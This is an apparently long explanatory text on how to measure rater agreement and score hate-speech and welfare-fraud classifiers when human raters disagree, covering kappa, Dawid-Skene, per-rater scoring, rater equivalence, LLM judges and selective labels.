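Suppose nobody makes mistakes, and of 100 raters 40 think only "hateful" is a reasonable label for the pest control post, 30 think only "not hateful" is, and 30 would accept either. If the undecided 30 play safe and choose "hateful", the result is 70 to 30. If they give the author the benefit of the doubt, it is 40 to 60. The official label flips although nobody has changed their mind about the post. The forced answers alone don't reveal which of these things happened, so the tester should put the multiple-answer question to at least some of the raters.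 (The choice of format can also change which system comes out best.)

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports on raters who judged whether one sentence follows from another and could choose several labels. They chose only one label in 83% of responses, and much of the variation came from differences between people who were each fairly definite. Judgments about hate speech could be different, but the study is a reason not to assume that most disagreement comes from indecision.

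### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two raters gave the same label. Like accuracy, it is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two raters have each read 1,000 posts:

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| A: not hateful | 7 | 980 | 987 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

They agree on 985 posts, or 98.5%. But somebody who marked every post "not hateful" without reading them would agree with rater B on 988.

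Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that one would expect if each rater had handed out the same number of "hateful" labels at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Rater A used "hateful" for 1.3% of posts and rater B for 1.2%. By chance, both would say "hateful" with probability 0.013 × 0.012 and both would say "not hateful" with probability 0.987 × 0.988, for a total of about 0.9753. Kappa is then (0.985 − 0.9753) / (1 − 0.9753), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the person who never read the posts would score.

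Cohen's kappa works for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Here D_o is the observed rate of disagreement, 15 in 1,000 or 0.015. D_e is the expected rate of disagreement if pairs were drawn at random from the pool of all 2,000 labels. With 25 "hateful" labels in the pool, D_e is about 0.0247, and alpha is also about 0.39. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of raters, even when some raters skipped some cases. It can also handle graded scales, where the tester may want a split between 4 and 5 to count for less than a split between 1 and 5.

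Other coefficients define chance differently and can give very different values. Gwet's AC1, another common measure, is 0.98 for the same table. A report that mentions "chance-corrected agreement of 0.98" could therefore describe two people who agreed on only 5 of the 20 posts that either of them found hateful. Naming the coefficient and publishing the counts avoids this ambiguity.

There is no accepted minimum score for agreement between annotators. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that researchers argue for different thresholds and that many hate speech studies report no agreement score at all. As a guide to typical scores, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 for sorting posts from several countries into hateful, offensive and neutral. Agreement was higher for telling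 violent from non-violent hate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.67, ranging from 0.45 to 0.79 between languages.

### Why high agreement can mislead

Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, object that these coefficients presuppose a single objective truth and penalise every departure from it. The opposite mistake, taking high agreement as proof that the labels are right, may be more tempting, but people can agree because they had the same teacher.

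Piot and colleagues compared each human rater with the consensus of the other two in several collections. The average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.84 in DETESTS, a Spanish collection about stereotypes of immigrants, but only 0.47 in HateXplain. According to Rosso and colleagues, the DETESTS raters were one expert linguist and two students trained for the job, whereas crowdworkers labelled HateXplain. The collections also differ in language and topic, so training may not fully explain the difference in agreement.

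Adding a new rater is a more direct check. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater joined two who had worked together in earlier rounds, and agreement on whether a post contained stigma fell to 0.39. The new rater's AC1 was 0.08 with one of the returning raters and 0.11 with the other. The new rater may have been careless or needed more practice. The returning raters may also have developed shared habits that the written instructions did not convey, in which case someone reading those instructions wouldn't know what the labels meant.

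Caseworkers in a welfare office may agree because a manager has taught them all to treat a missing payslip as a sign of fraud. Agreement can also hide differences of interpretation. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked raters to explain their answers about whether one sentence followed from another, and found that in about 13% of the items people chose the same label after understanding the text differently.

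### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the neutral term "human label variation" for differences between raters, since many of them are not mistakes. A tester still has to find out which differences are mistakes. A careless rater needs replacing, and an ambiguous post may need more context or a clearer rule. If the raters differ in their values, training should not be expected to make them agree unless it gets them to apply someone else's values.

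One way to find out why judgments differ is to go through the disagreements by hand. *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments, sorted its disagreements into errors, differences of perspective, cases where both answers were correct, cases that followed from an earlier disagreement about the same comment, and cases that could not be placed. It also found that one disagreement often couldn't be understood without looking at the others. Several methods that take less work give partial evidence.

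The simplest check on raters is to include a few cases with obvious answers. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues did this in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023). These cases and a question about the definition of hate speech together excluded 371 of 1,228 recruits, or 30%. But the answers must be obvious to everyone. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation* was going to use 12 items as checks because earlier raters had all agreed on them, but the new raters disagreed about those too. Excluding raters who fail checks like these may mean excluding people for having a different opinion.

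Asking a rater the same question twice is a good test of carelessness. People may disagree about the best flavour of ice cream, an example from *An Information Retrieval Approach*, but each should name the same flavour when asked again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) suggests comparing this self-consistency with agreement between raters. If raters contradict one another but not themselves, they probably have different perspectives. If they also contradict themselves, the case is probably ambiguous or their work is poor.

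In their own experiment, 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 items from each of four language tasks twice, two weeks apart. All the items had divided earlier raters. On average, people repeated their own answer only 74% of the time. For offensive language, raters matched themselves 74.4% of the time and one another 68.3%. They were therefore almost as likely to disagree with their own earlier answers as with other raters, which suggests that much of the disagreement didn't come from settled differences of value.

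Abercrombie and colleagues then asked two trained researchers to label each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These labels did not match the pattern of consistency, and the researchers hardly agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02 for one of the other tasks. The study was small, but it did not confirm that repeating questions can distinguish ambiguity from differences of perspective. Repeating questions is still useful for measuring how stable the labels are, though Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers reporting such a measure in an archive of more than 80,000 on language technology.

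Another method is to ask raters how sure they are. In *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025) used ratings of 90 German sentences about women by 43 people. The raters scored each sentence from 1 to 7 for hatefulness, then their own confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated how far each rating was from the average of everyone else's. A rating far from that average counts as a subjective opinion if the rater was confident, but may be little more than a guess if the rater was unsure.

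| | Close to the others | Far from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1,137 ratings | 881 ratings |
| Unsure | 775 ratings | 570 ratings |

For "The Gender-Pay-Gap is not a problem of sexism", ratings most often fell in the bottom right cell. Raters scored "Equality is a human rights issue" differently but were confident in their scores. An ordinary agreement score would count an unsure rating close to the average as a success.

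The raters' eye movements partly support the confidence scores, since people reread a sentence more when they were less sure of their answer. The counts in the table are less informative than they look because Alaçam and colleagues measured confidence relative to each rater's own average, so even someone who was sure of almost everything would have some "unsure" ratings. A confident rater may also have misread the sentence.

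If a disagreement comes from values, the labels should also correlate with other characteristics of the raters. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this with 857 American adults who passed their checks, about half Democrats and half Republicans. The participants rated eight social groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and liberals, for friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence on a scale from 1 to 8. They then labelled 56 posts that mentioned these groups. The posts were chosen because experts had disagreed about how to label them.

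Participants labelled 3.0% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point they gave that group for intelligence, the researchers' measure of perceived competence. Over the full seven-point range, the increase is about 23%. Each extra point was also associated with 25.2% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. These associations don't prove that the stereotype caused the label, and the effect per point is small. But raters who see a group as less intelligent could well produce an answer key that labels fewer posts about that group as hate speech.

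Other studies also find that judgments vary with raters' attitudes and backgrounds. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites an experiment in which people with stronger anti-Black prejudice were more inclined to defend hate speech against Black people as free speech. Röttger and colleagues mention findings that raters who are not Black are more likely to call African American English toxic, and that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely to call social media comments toxic. Experts disagree too. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), an earlier version of the work by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, an average of 30% of the pairs of expert raters disagreed about posts that named a social group, compared with 13% for other posts.

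A tester who compares groups should look at the spread within each group as well as the gap between their averages. If women disagree with one another about a post as much as they disagree with men, gender explains little of the disagreement about that post.

Finally, the tester can ask raters for their reasons. HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that led them to their labels. On 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, raters split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues checked whether the raters who split this way had noticed different things. In 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words that either rater highlighted were highlighted by both, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words.

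This is fairly good evidence against carelessness, since people who skimmed the post would be unlikely to highlight the same words. It is weaker evidence against ambiguity, because two readers could both highlight "pest control" even if one took it as a slur and the other as a joke about the state of the building. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, they cannot separate cultural differences from personal quirks or completely rule out misreading.

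Written explanations would reveal more than highlighting does. According to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), one difficulty in labelling hate speech is distinguishing hostility to a group from criticism of a policy. If two people disagree about "Refugees should not receive government assistance", a one-sentence explanation from each will usually show whether one read it as a point about the budget and the other as hostility to refugees.

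A classifier's own uncertainty seems to be a poor substitute for human judgments in identifying contested cases. *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) tested several ways of using the uncertainty of classifiers trained on majority labels for this purpose. The best correlations with actual disagreement between raters were only about 0.2 for emotions and film reviews, and generally much lower for hate speech.

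### Estimating a hidden true label

Testers often use a statistical model to combine labels, giving more weight to better raters. Dawid and Skene published the best-known model in 1979. It makes three assumptions. First, every case has one true label, which nobody observes. Second, for each true label, a rater has a fixed chance of reporting each possible label. A strict rater, for instance, might call 95% of hateful posts hateful but also 20% of harmless ones. Third, among cases with the same true label, one rater's mistakes don't make another's more or less likely.

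The calculation goes round in a loop. It usually begins by treating the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels. The next step compares each rater's answers with those guesses to estimate that rater's error rates. The program then works out afresh how probable each label is for each case, giving more weight to raters with low error rates. For a case with labels l₁, l₂ and so on, the probability that the true label is k is proportional to

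p(k) × π₁(k, l₁) × π₂(k, l₂) × …,

where p(k) is how common label k is overall and π₁(k, l₁) is the chance that rater 1 answers l₁ when the truth is k. The new probabilities give better estimates of the error rates, those give better probabilities, and the program repeats the two steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose three clerks check whether an applicant's payslips add up to the income she declared. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, and both answers are equally common. The most accurate clerk finds a discrepancy and the other two don't. The odds in favour of a discrepancy are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1, so the model's answer is that there is a discrepancy, although a majority vote would give the opposite answer. This result is sensible because the question has a correct answer. It would be less sensible if the clerks had all learned the same wrong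 method, because their mistakes would not be independent and the model would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

The assumption that each post has one true label fails for the pest control post. Suppose five people label each post, four from the town and one from the hostel, and the hostel resident consistently sees contempt in posts that the others find harmless. The program starts from the majority vote, so it counts her dissent as error. If it estimates her accuracy at 70% and everyone else's at 95%, then when she alone calls the post hateful, the odds that it is hateful come to (0.7/0.3) × (0.05/0.95)⁴, or about 1 to 56,000. The program therefore treats the post as almost certainly harmless, even though her objection is sincere. If she disagreed with the majority more than half the time, the program would even treat her "hateful" label as evidence that a post was harmless.

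More data will not solve this problem, which comes from allowing each item only one true label. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) demonstrate the problem by simulating 150 raters whose real opinions they knew, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. On some items the two groups truly disagreed, and some raters answered at random. As the share of divisive items grew, the Dawid-Skene model and its successors still recovered the majority's opinion but got the minority's wrong more often.

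Ivey and colleagues' alternative model gives each case a separate true label for each group. It assumes that a rater either reports their group's label or answers carelessly, according to habits it estimates for that person. The model can therefore distinguish a rater who disagrees with everyone from one who disagrees with the majority but agrees with others in a minority. In the simulations, it recovered both groups' opinions much better, and its estimates of each rater's carefulness correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a close relative of the Dawid-Skene model.

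It was still less accurate for the minority. With five labels per item and a fifth of raters in the minority, about a third of items would have no minority rater, so a tester who cares about a small group's view has to recruit its members in a higher proportion than their share of the population. The simulation also gave every careful member of a group the same opinion, whereas real residents of the hostel would differ. The tester has to choose the groups in advance, and someone else may reasonably prefer different ones, which is a good reason to publish every rater's individual labels, with names removed, alongside the model's results.

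## Scoring a system against people who disagree

A tester who has kept every rater's labels can score a system against them in two ways. Most testers take a majority vote on each case and count how often the system matches it. The alternative is to compare the system with each rater separately and average the scores. Resnick, Kong and colleagues argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that the alternative is usually better.

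### What a majority vote hides

Suppose five raters label the same ten posts as hateful or not. They agree unanimously on five posts and split 3-2 on the other five. System A always gives the majority's answer, so it scores 100% against the majority. If it is instead scored against each rater separately and the scores are averaged, it gets (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.6)/10, or 80%, because it agrees with all five raters on the unanimous posts but only three on the others.

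System B agrees with all five raters on the unanimous posts but gives the minority's answer on the split ones. System C gives the majority's answer on the split posts but contradicts all five raters on the unanimous ones.

| | Against the majority | One rater at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A: matches every majority | 100% | 80% |
| B: misses only the split posts | 50% | 70% |
| C: misses only the unanimous posts | 50% | 30% |

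Almost anyone would rather use B than C, but the majority vote gives them the same score.

In this example 80% is also the highest score any system could get, because no answer to a split post can agree with more than three of the five raters. A tester should publish this ceiling with the score, because 78% would be nearly perfect here but mediocre on posts about which people rarely disagree. A low ceiling may also be a reason not to classify at all. Resnick and colleagues suggest that if even the best available process agrees too rarely with human labels, a company might decide against moderating, much as many newspapers turned off their comment sections.

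Precision works the same way. Say the majority found five of the ten posts hateful, two of them unanimously and three by 3-2. System A flags exactly those five, so its precision is 100% against the majority but averages (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.6)/5, or 76%, against individual raters.

The argument for averaging starts from what the score is supposed to estimate. Let sᵢ be the share of the population that would call post i hateful, and let cᵢ be 1 if the system flags the post and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that the system agrees with a randomly chosen person about a randomly chosen post is

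U = (1/n) × Σ [cᵢsᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)(1 − sᵢ)],

where n is the number of posts. A single randomly chosen rater calls post i hateful with probability sᵢ, so on average the system's score against one rater equals U. Adding raters and averaging their scores makes the estimate more precise without pushing it up or down.

Scoring a system against a majority vote can inflate its score. Suppose 60% of people would call each post in a collection hateful, and the system flags every post. It agrees with a random person 60% of the time. On average, it agrees with the majority of three raters 65% of the time and with the majority of 25 raters 85% of the time, and its expected score approaches 100% as the panel grows. The tester can make the system look better by hiring more raters, even though people's opinions of the posts haven't changed.

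Scoring a system against one rater at a time assumes that each label is what the rater really thinks. Resnick and colleagues concede that slips and inattention would bias this method. When Abercrombie and colleagues asked crowdworkers the same questions twice, the workers repeated their answers only 74% of the time, so a system may lose many points for disagreeing with labels that the raters themselves might change if asked again.

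### Choosing a method

According to Resnick and colleagues, how to score a system on a task depends on whether each case has an objective answer and whether a mistake does the same harm no matter how obvious the case was. They call the second property equanimity.

| Objective answer? | Every error equally bad? | How to score |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | One rater at a time |
| Yes | No, obvious mistakes are worse | One rater at a time, as a practical approximation |
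| Yes | Yes, and true answers are available | Against the true answers |
| Yes | Yes, but no true answers are available | No method has a theoretical justification |

A claim to predict what users will find hateful belongs in the top row. Where a claim to follow a policy belongs depends on how the platform views its policy. The platform may hold that the policy settles every post, in which case disagreement only shows that a post is hard to judge. Or it may treat the policy as general guidance, so that a post 90% of raters call dehumanizing is more dehumanizing than one 60% do. If an appeals panel has ruled on the posts, a tester can use its rulings as the correct answers.

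Whether all errors are equally bad depends on whose harm the tester counts. In Resnick and colleagues' example, a missed tumour hurts the patient just as much if it was hard to see, but the hospital may face more legal trouble for missing one that 90% of radiologists would have caught. Similarly, a wrongly accused welfare applicant suffers the same whether or not the mistake was blatant, but a blatant mistake embarrasses the welfare office more. An office that uses this embarrassment to justify scoring its model one caseworker at a time puts its own interests first. The claim form's entry for consequences should therefore record who bears them.

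The approximation in the second row can also fail when caseworkers share a mistaken belief. For example, if they all believe that a missing payslip indicates fraud, the answers that look like the system's most obvious errors may be correct.

Resnick and colleagues think testers will seldom be in the bottom row, because objective facts tend to come out eventually, as when a biopsy confirms a tumour or an investigation confirms fraud. This is less reassuring for the cases at issue here, because welfare offices investigate only the applications they choose to, and an army may never find out whether someone it targeted belonged to a militant group.

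### When there is a true answer but nobody has it

An example adapted from Resnick and colleagues shows how badly a test can mislead when it scores systems by their agreement with imperfect labels. Caseworkers have labelled 100 files, and 10 of their labels are wrong. System D is right about every file, so it disagrees with the 10 wrong labels and scores 90%. System E repeats the caseworkers' 10 mistakes and makes 10 more on other files, so it also scores 90%, although it is right about only 80 files.

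To tell D from E, the tester would need to know how often the system makes the same mistakes as the caseworkers. Knowing that caseworkers are wrong 10% of the time wouldn't help. Some statistical corrections assume that the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, an assumption Resnick and colleagues consider generally unsafe. The assumption is especially doubtful for a model trained on the same office's past decisions, since the model may have learned the office's mistakes.

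A larger panel reduces the problem if the raters make independent mistakes and are usually right. Resnick and colleagues calculated scores for a hypothetical system that is right 99% of the time when half of all cases belong to the category. Their noisiest raters correctly labelled 80% of the cases in the category and 70% of the others. The system scored 74% against one such rater and 88% against the majority of five. Even with better raters, whose Cohen's kappa was 0.82, the system scored only 94% against one of them.

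No finite panel is guaranteed to give a system the same score it would get against the correct answers. A perfect system should score 100%, but its expected score is lower if there is any chance that the panel's majority is wrong about a case. A larger panel does not protect against mistakes that its members share.

Panels can also put two systems in the wrong order. In one of Resnick and colleagues' constructed scenarios, raters are nearly unanimous about some cases and split 54 to 46 on others:

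| Scored against | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 74% | 64% |
| One rater | 61.52% | 61.44% |
| Majority of three raters | 63.14% | 63.31% |

Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal is tiny, and in one of their other scenarios it occurs only within a narrow range of error rates. The shrinking gap is more worrying in practice. The first system is right ten percentage points more often, but no test of ordinary size would detect the difference using either kind of human label. Resnick and colleagues therefore urge managers to get true answers for at least a sample of cases.

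### How much scores fall in practice

Gordon and colleagues made an early measurement of the effect in 2021. They treated labels as noisy evidence of each rater's underlying opinion of each item, estimated those opinions from the pattern of labels, and scored the classifier against them. For toxic comment detection, a standard score is the chance that the classifier rates a toxic comment above a harmless one, and guessing would earn 0.5. This score fell from 0.95 to at most 0.73 under their method, because the classifier often disagreed with the individual people it was supposed to serve.

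Muhumuza and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026 by splitting the HateXplain test posts into those on which the three raters had agreed and those on which they hadn't. A classifier trained on majority labels correctly classified roughly 80% of the agreed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. A classifier trained on soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each answer, did about the same. A model that learned to predict each annotator separately did worse. Its accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on disputed posts than on agreed ones, and it was right about only 24.5% of the disputed "offensive" posts. They tried three increasingly sophisticated remedies in all, and none restored accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive.

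Some of this drop probably comes from the labels used to score the classifiers. Suppose that 60% of a population would call a post hateful and that three raters split 2-1 over it. The two who agree will match the population's majority view only 60% of the time, so a system that always gave that view would score about 60% on such posts, close to what these classifiers managed. The calculation is rough, because HateXplain has three labels and nobody knows the population's real opinion. But it suggests that better training could raise scores on these posts only slightly, which fits Muhumuza and colleagues' conclusion that the remedy is to change how people collect the labels.

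### Scoring the system's confidence

Accuracy also ignores the system's confidence. Imagine that 60% of raters find the pest control post hateful. One system gives it a score of 0.6 and another gives it 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, both flag the post and match the majority.

Soft-label scoring compares the system's number with the share of raters. A common measure is cross-entropy. For each rater, the tester takes the probability that the system assigned to that rater's label, calculates minus its logarithm to base 2, and averages the results. Lower is better. For a post that a share s of raters call hateful and to which the system gives probability p, the formula is

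CE = −s × log₂(p) − (1 − s) × log₂(1 − p).

With s = 0.6, the system that answered 0.6 gets 0.97 and the one that answered 0.99 gets 2.67. A system that answered 0.5 to everything would get 1, so the confident system is less informative about this post than one that ignores the post's content.

On HateXplain, when the classifier trained on majority labels was wrong about a boundary case, its average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.495 for the model of individual annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues warn that standard metrics won't detect this false certainty. Cross-entropy would detect it, because it penalizes confident errors most heavily.

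A soft-label score is fair only if the system's number is meant to estimate the share of people who would agree. A model built to follow a policy might answer 0.99 because it is nearly certain how the appeals panel would rule, even if the public is split 60 to 40. Language models that reason before they answer tend to produce numbers close to 0 or 1, so they will score badly on contested posts unless the developer averages several runs or otherwise adjusts the numbers.

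### How many raters a system is worth

A manager who hears that a system scored 76% also needs to know how well people score. Resnick and colleagues make this comparison using rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose combined judgment scores as well as the system.

To calculate the rater equivalence, the tester sets aside one rater's label for each post, then predicts it by combining the labels of a panel of some of the remaining raters, for instance by majority vote. The tester scores these predictions, repeats the process with many random choices of raters, and averages the results. Doing this for panels of one, two, three and more raters gives a power curve, a graph of how the score changes with panel size. The rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the system's own score, which is also measured against single raters' labels. It need not be a whole number,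 and a figure of 1.96 corresponds to asking two people about 96% of the posts and one person about the rest.

Take a large collection in which everyone agrees about half of the posts and 60% of people favour one answer to each of the others. Panels that decide by majority vote would agree with a further rater this often:

| Panel size | Agreement with another rater |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% |
| 3 | 76.5% |
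| 5 | 76.8% |
| 25 | 78.5% |
| Unlimited | 80.0% |

A system that scored 76.5% would be equivalent to three raters, and one that scored 78.5% to 25. On a test of 1,000 posts, chance alone could move either score by a percentage point. Because the score rises so little as raters are added, "equivalent to five people" is a very uncertain figure and needs a margin of error.

The same thing happened when Resnick and colleagues reanalysed an early classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, built by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. After adjusting its probabilities to match how often raters saw an attack, they estimated that it was worth 7.63 raters, with a wide margin of error. Without the adjustment, the estimate was 4.24. The developers had found that the classifier beat groups of three people and lost to groups of five, but they had used a different sample of comments and treated the majority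 view of ten raters as the truth.

The estimate was 0.48 for a classifier that rated the credibility of news events. Asking a single person about 48% of the events and giving a standard answer for the rest would work as well. The classifier's developers had reported precision and recall of 50% to 75%, and few readers would have guessed from those figures that it was almost useless. Raters called 83.1% of the events in its most credible group "certainly accurate", compared with 77.7% in its least credible group.

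The result also depends on how the tester combines the panel's answers. Resnick and colleagues tested how well votes on Reddit predict which of two images people prefer. When each panel simply reported its own split as a probability, the votes predicted as well as 11.41 raters. This method makes a panel of one always 100% certain, which cross-entropy penalizes severely. Resnick and colleagues prefer a method that also uses the labels on other items. If 90% of other items with two "yes" labels and a "no" received another "yes", it predicts 0.9. This method is fairer to the human raters, and under it the same votes predicted only as well as 2.39 raters. A vendor who combines human answers poorly can therefore make a system look several times better than it is.

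The people and the system must also face the same standard. In the example with ten posts, system A agrees with the majority 100% of the time, while two randomly chosen raters agree with each other 70% of the time. Anyone who put those figures side by side would conclude that the system beat humans by 30 points. Scored against one rater at a time, as the humans were, it gets 80%. (Whether it would improve on the human process already in use is a separate question.)

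### Scores that depend on who was asked

An average over all raters can hide a group that the system serves badly. Suppose four people from the town and one resident of the hostel label 100 posts. The four always agree with one another, but the resident disagrees with them on 30 posts. A system that always sides with the town matches 100% of the majority labels and 94% of all individual labels. Scoring each group separately shows that the system matches 100% of the town's labels and 70% of the hostel resident's.

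Both averages are correct for this set of raters, but neither shows that the person with the most at stake disagrees with nearly a third of the system's decisions. With only one resident, the tester can't tell a view common in the hostel from one person's opinion. A tester who reports scores by group therefore needs enough raters in each group, and the overall average has to reflect the makeup of the population named in the claim. Resnick and colleagues recommend also calculating rater equivalence separately for each group. They cite a study by Sen and colleagues in which algorithms that did well against labels from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, could do worse against labels from other groups.

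A tester could use a model to predict the answers of a group that is hard to recruit. Resnick and colleagues see some promise in models trained on individual raters' labels, but they also cite findings by Wang and colleagues that language models tend to misrepresent marginalized groups, giving answers closer to outsiders' stereotypes than to what members think. Simulating hostel residents' answers might therefore hide the disagreement the tester wanted to measure.

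Changing the raters can change scores even if no group is missing. If the tester used only three of the five raters in the example with ten posts, each split post would have a 30% chance of getting the opposite label, and System A's expected score would fall from 100% to 85%.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects rankings by repeatedly ranking the same AI systems using different subsets of the raters. It also compared majority voting with a new method that estimates each rater's error rates, much as the Dawid-Skene model does. Where the correct label is in doubt, the new method gives a system partial credit instead of settling on one label.

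The effect was clearest on MT-Bench, a collection in which 65 people judged answers from six chatbots and were unanimous about only 16.6% of them. The standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.26 places with majority voting and 0.20 with the new method. The two best chatbots were almost tied, and counting ties between answers as wins reversed their order. On a small collection of medical summaries with only two raters, the new method was slightly less stable than majority voting (0.59 places against 0.50).

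Rankings didn't change on ConvAbuse, a collection of abusive conversations with chatbots, or on a collection that tests whether summaries are accurate. This is weak evidence that rankings stay the same when raters mostly agree, because each comparison involved only two systems, and their scores were far apart.

These effects are modest, which suggests that a tester should first check whether the choice of raters changes the ranking. The tester can leave out some of the raters at random, rank the systems again, and report how often the order changes. If two systems often switch order, the test hasn't shown that either is better. A stable ranking can still be wrong, since raters with the same bias will produce the same order every time.

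### Choosing a language model to act as a rater

Human labels are expensive, so many testers use a language model to rate another system's output. They usually choose this judge by checking how often its answers match people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that testers can pick the wrong model this way if raters have to choose one answer when several seem reasonable.

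Take the 100 raters who judged the pest control post in the earlier example, and suppose that the 30 who would accept either label choose "hateful" when forced. The tester runs two candidate judges 100 times each:

| | Only "hateful" | Either | Only "not hateful" | Picks "hateful" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Judge X | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Judge Y | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

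Judge Y matches the forced answers exactly, so the usual check selects it. Judge X interprets the post just as the raters do but breaks ties the other way. Suppose the platform leaves up any post that at least half of people could accept as "not hateful". The raters and Judge X both reach 60% and would leave the post up, but Judge Y reaches only 30% and would take it down.

Guerdan and colleagues ran experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the case with the largest gap, the judge selected by the usual approach performed 31% worse than the one selected by comparing every answer that raters considered reasonable. The existing datasets contained only forced answers, so the researchers had to test different assumptions about which other answers the raters would have accepted. Asking raters for both forced answers and all the answers they consider reasonable avoids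 this guesswork. In the experiments, about 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to get most of the benefit.

### Whether prejudice can become the right answer

Scoring a system against one rater at a time can seem to make prejudice the standard of correctness. If 70% of raters see nothing wrong with a common insult to a minority, a system that lets the insult through scores 70% and a system that flags it scores 30%. This worry is realistic, because Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that people who thought a group less intelligent labelled fewer posts about it as hate speech.

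A majority vote would make this worse, since the two systems would then score 100% and 0%. Averaging at least keeps the 30% who object visible in the result.

Defenders can also reply that the score measures agreement, which nobody has to treat as truth. Resnick and colleagues define a system's usefulness as its average benefit to the population, following the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A high score supports the claim that the system predicts what people find hateful, but doesn't show that those people are right. A vendor who advertises the score as evidence that the system "detects hate speech" is making a different claim.

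This reply is sound but incomplete, because the average treats every disagreement as an equal loss. A hostel resident may have much more to lose if the post stays up than a passer-by has if it comes down. The tester could give the resident's judgment more weight, but someone with the authority to set the weights should choose them, and the tester should report both the weighted and unweighted scores.

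Another remedy is to ask raters to apply detailed guidelines instead of giving their opinions. A rater who personally finds an insult harmless can still recognise that the policy forbids it. The argument about prejudice then becomes one about the wording of the policy, which everyone can read. But raters' stereotypes may still affect how they read a borderline post.

Giving more weight to "reliable" raters is a poor remedy if the model estimates reliability from agreement with other raters. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that models like theirs can obscure genuine minority views when the models' assumptions are wrong, and that raters' bias may carry into the results. Scoring the system separately against each group of raters is better, provided the groups disagree. If everyone the tester recruits shares a prejudice, no way of scoring their labels will expose it. A critic would need other grounds,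 such as evidence of harm that the raters overlooked or an argument that the working definition is wrong.

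## Estimating errors in cases nobody investigated

A welfare office learns whether a claim was wrongful only if someone investigates it. If staff investigate 7 claims in every 100, the office has no findings on the other 93. The findings it does have are called selective labels, because they exist only for cases someone chose to investigate. A developer who trains or tests a fraud model on these labels learns nothing about the claims staff did not investigate.

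*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have turned up in court. Lakkaraju and colleagues set out this problem for machine learning in 2017, using bail as their main example. Medical researchers have known a similar problem as verification bias since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors give the definitive examination only to patients they already suspect are ill, estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

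A welfare model is easier to test than a bail model in one respect, because someone could still check a claim that was never investigated. When a defendant is detained, testers can't observe whether that person would have missed a court date if released.

Suppose caseworkers investigate almost every file with a missing payslip and almost none with tidy accounts. Claims supported by good forgeries get paid, and nobody records them as wrongful. A model trained on past investigations learns to flag missing payslips. It scores well on investigations that the developer held back for testing, because the forgeries are absent from those too. The same test can miss prejudice. If investigators go through one nationality's bank statements more thoroughly, they will find more mistakes there, and the model may learn to treat that nationality, or anything associated with it, as suspicious.

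### What a random audit adds

Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications and its system flags 700. Investigators examine all 700 and confirm that 350 are wrongful. Precision is 50%, but recall depends on how many of the 9,300 unexamined applications are also wrongful. Recall is 100% if none of them are and 3.6% (350/9,650) if all of them are, and the city's records can't narrow that range.

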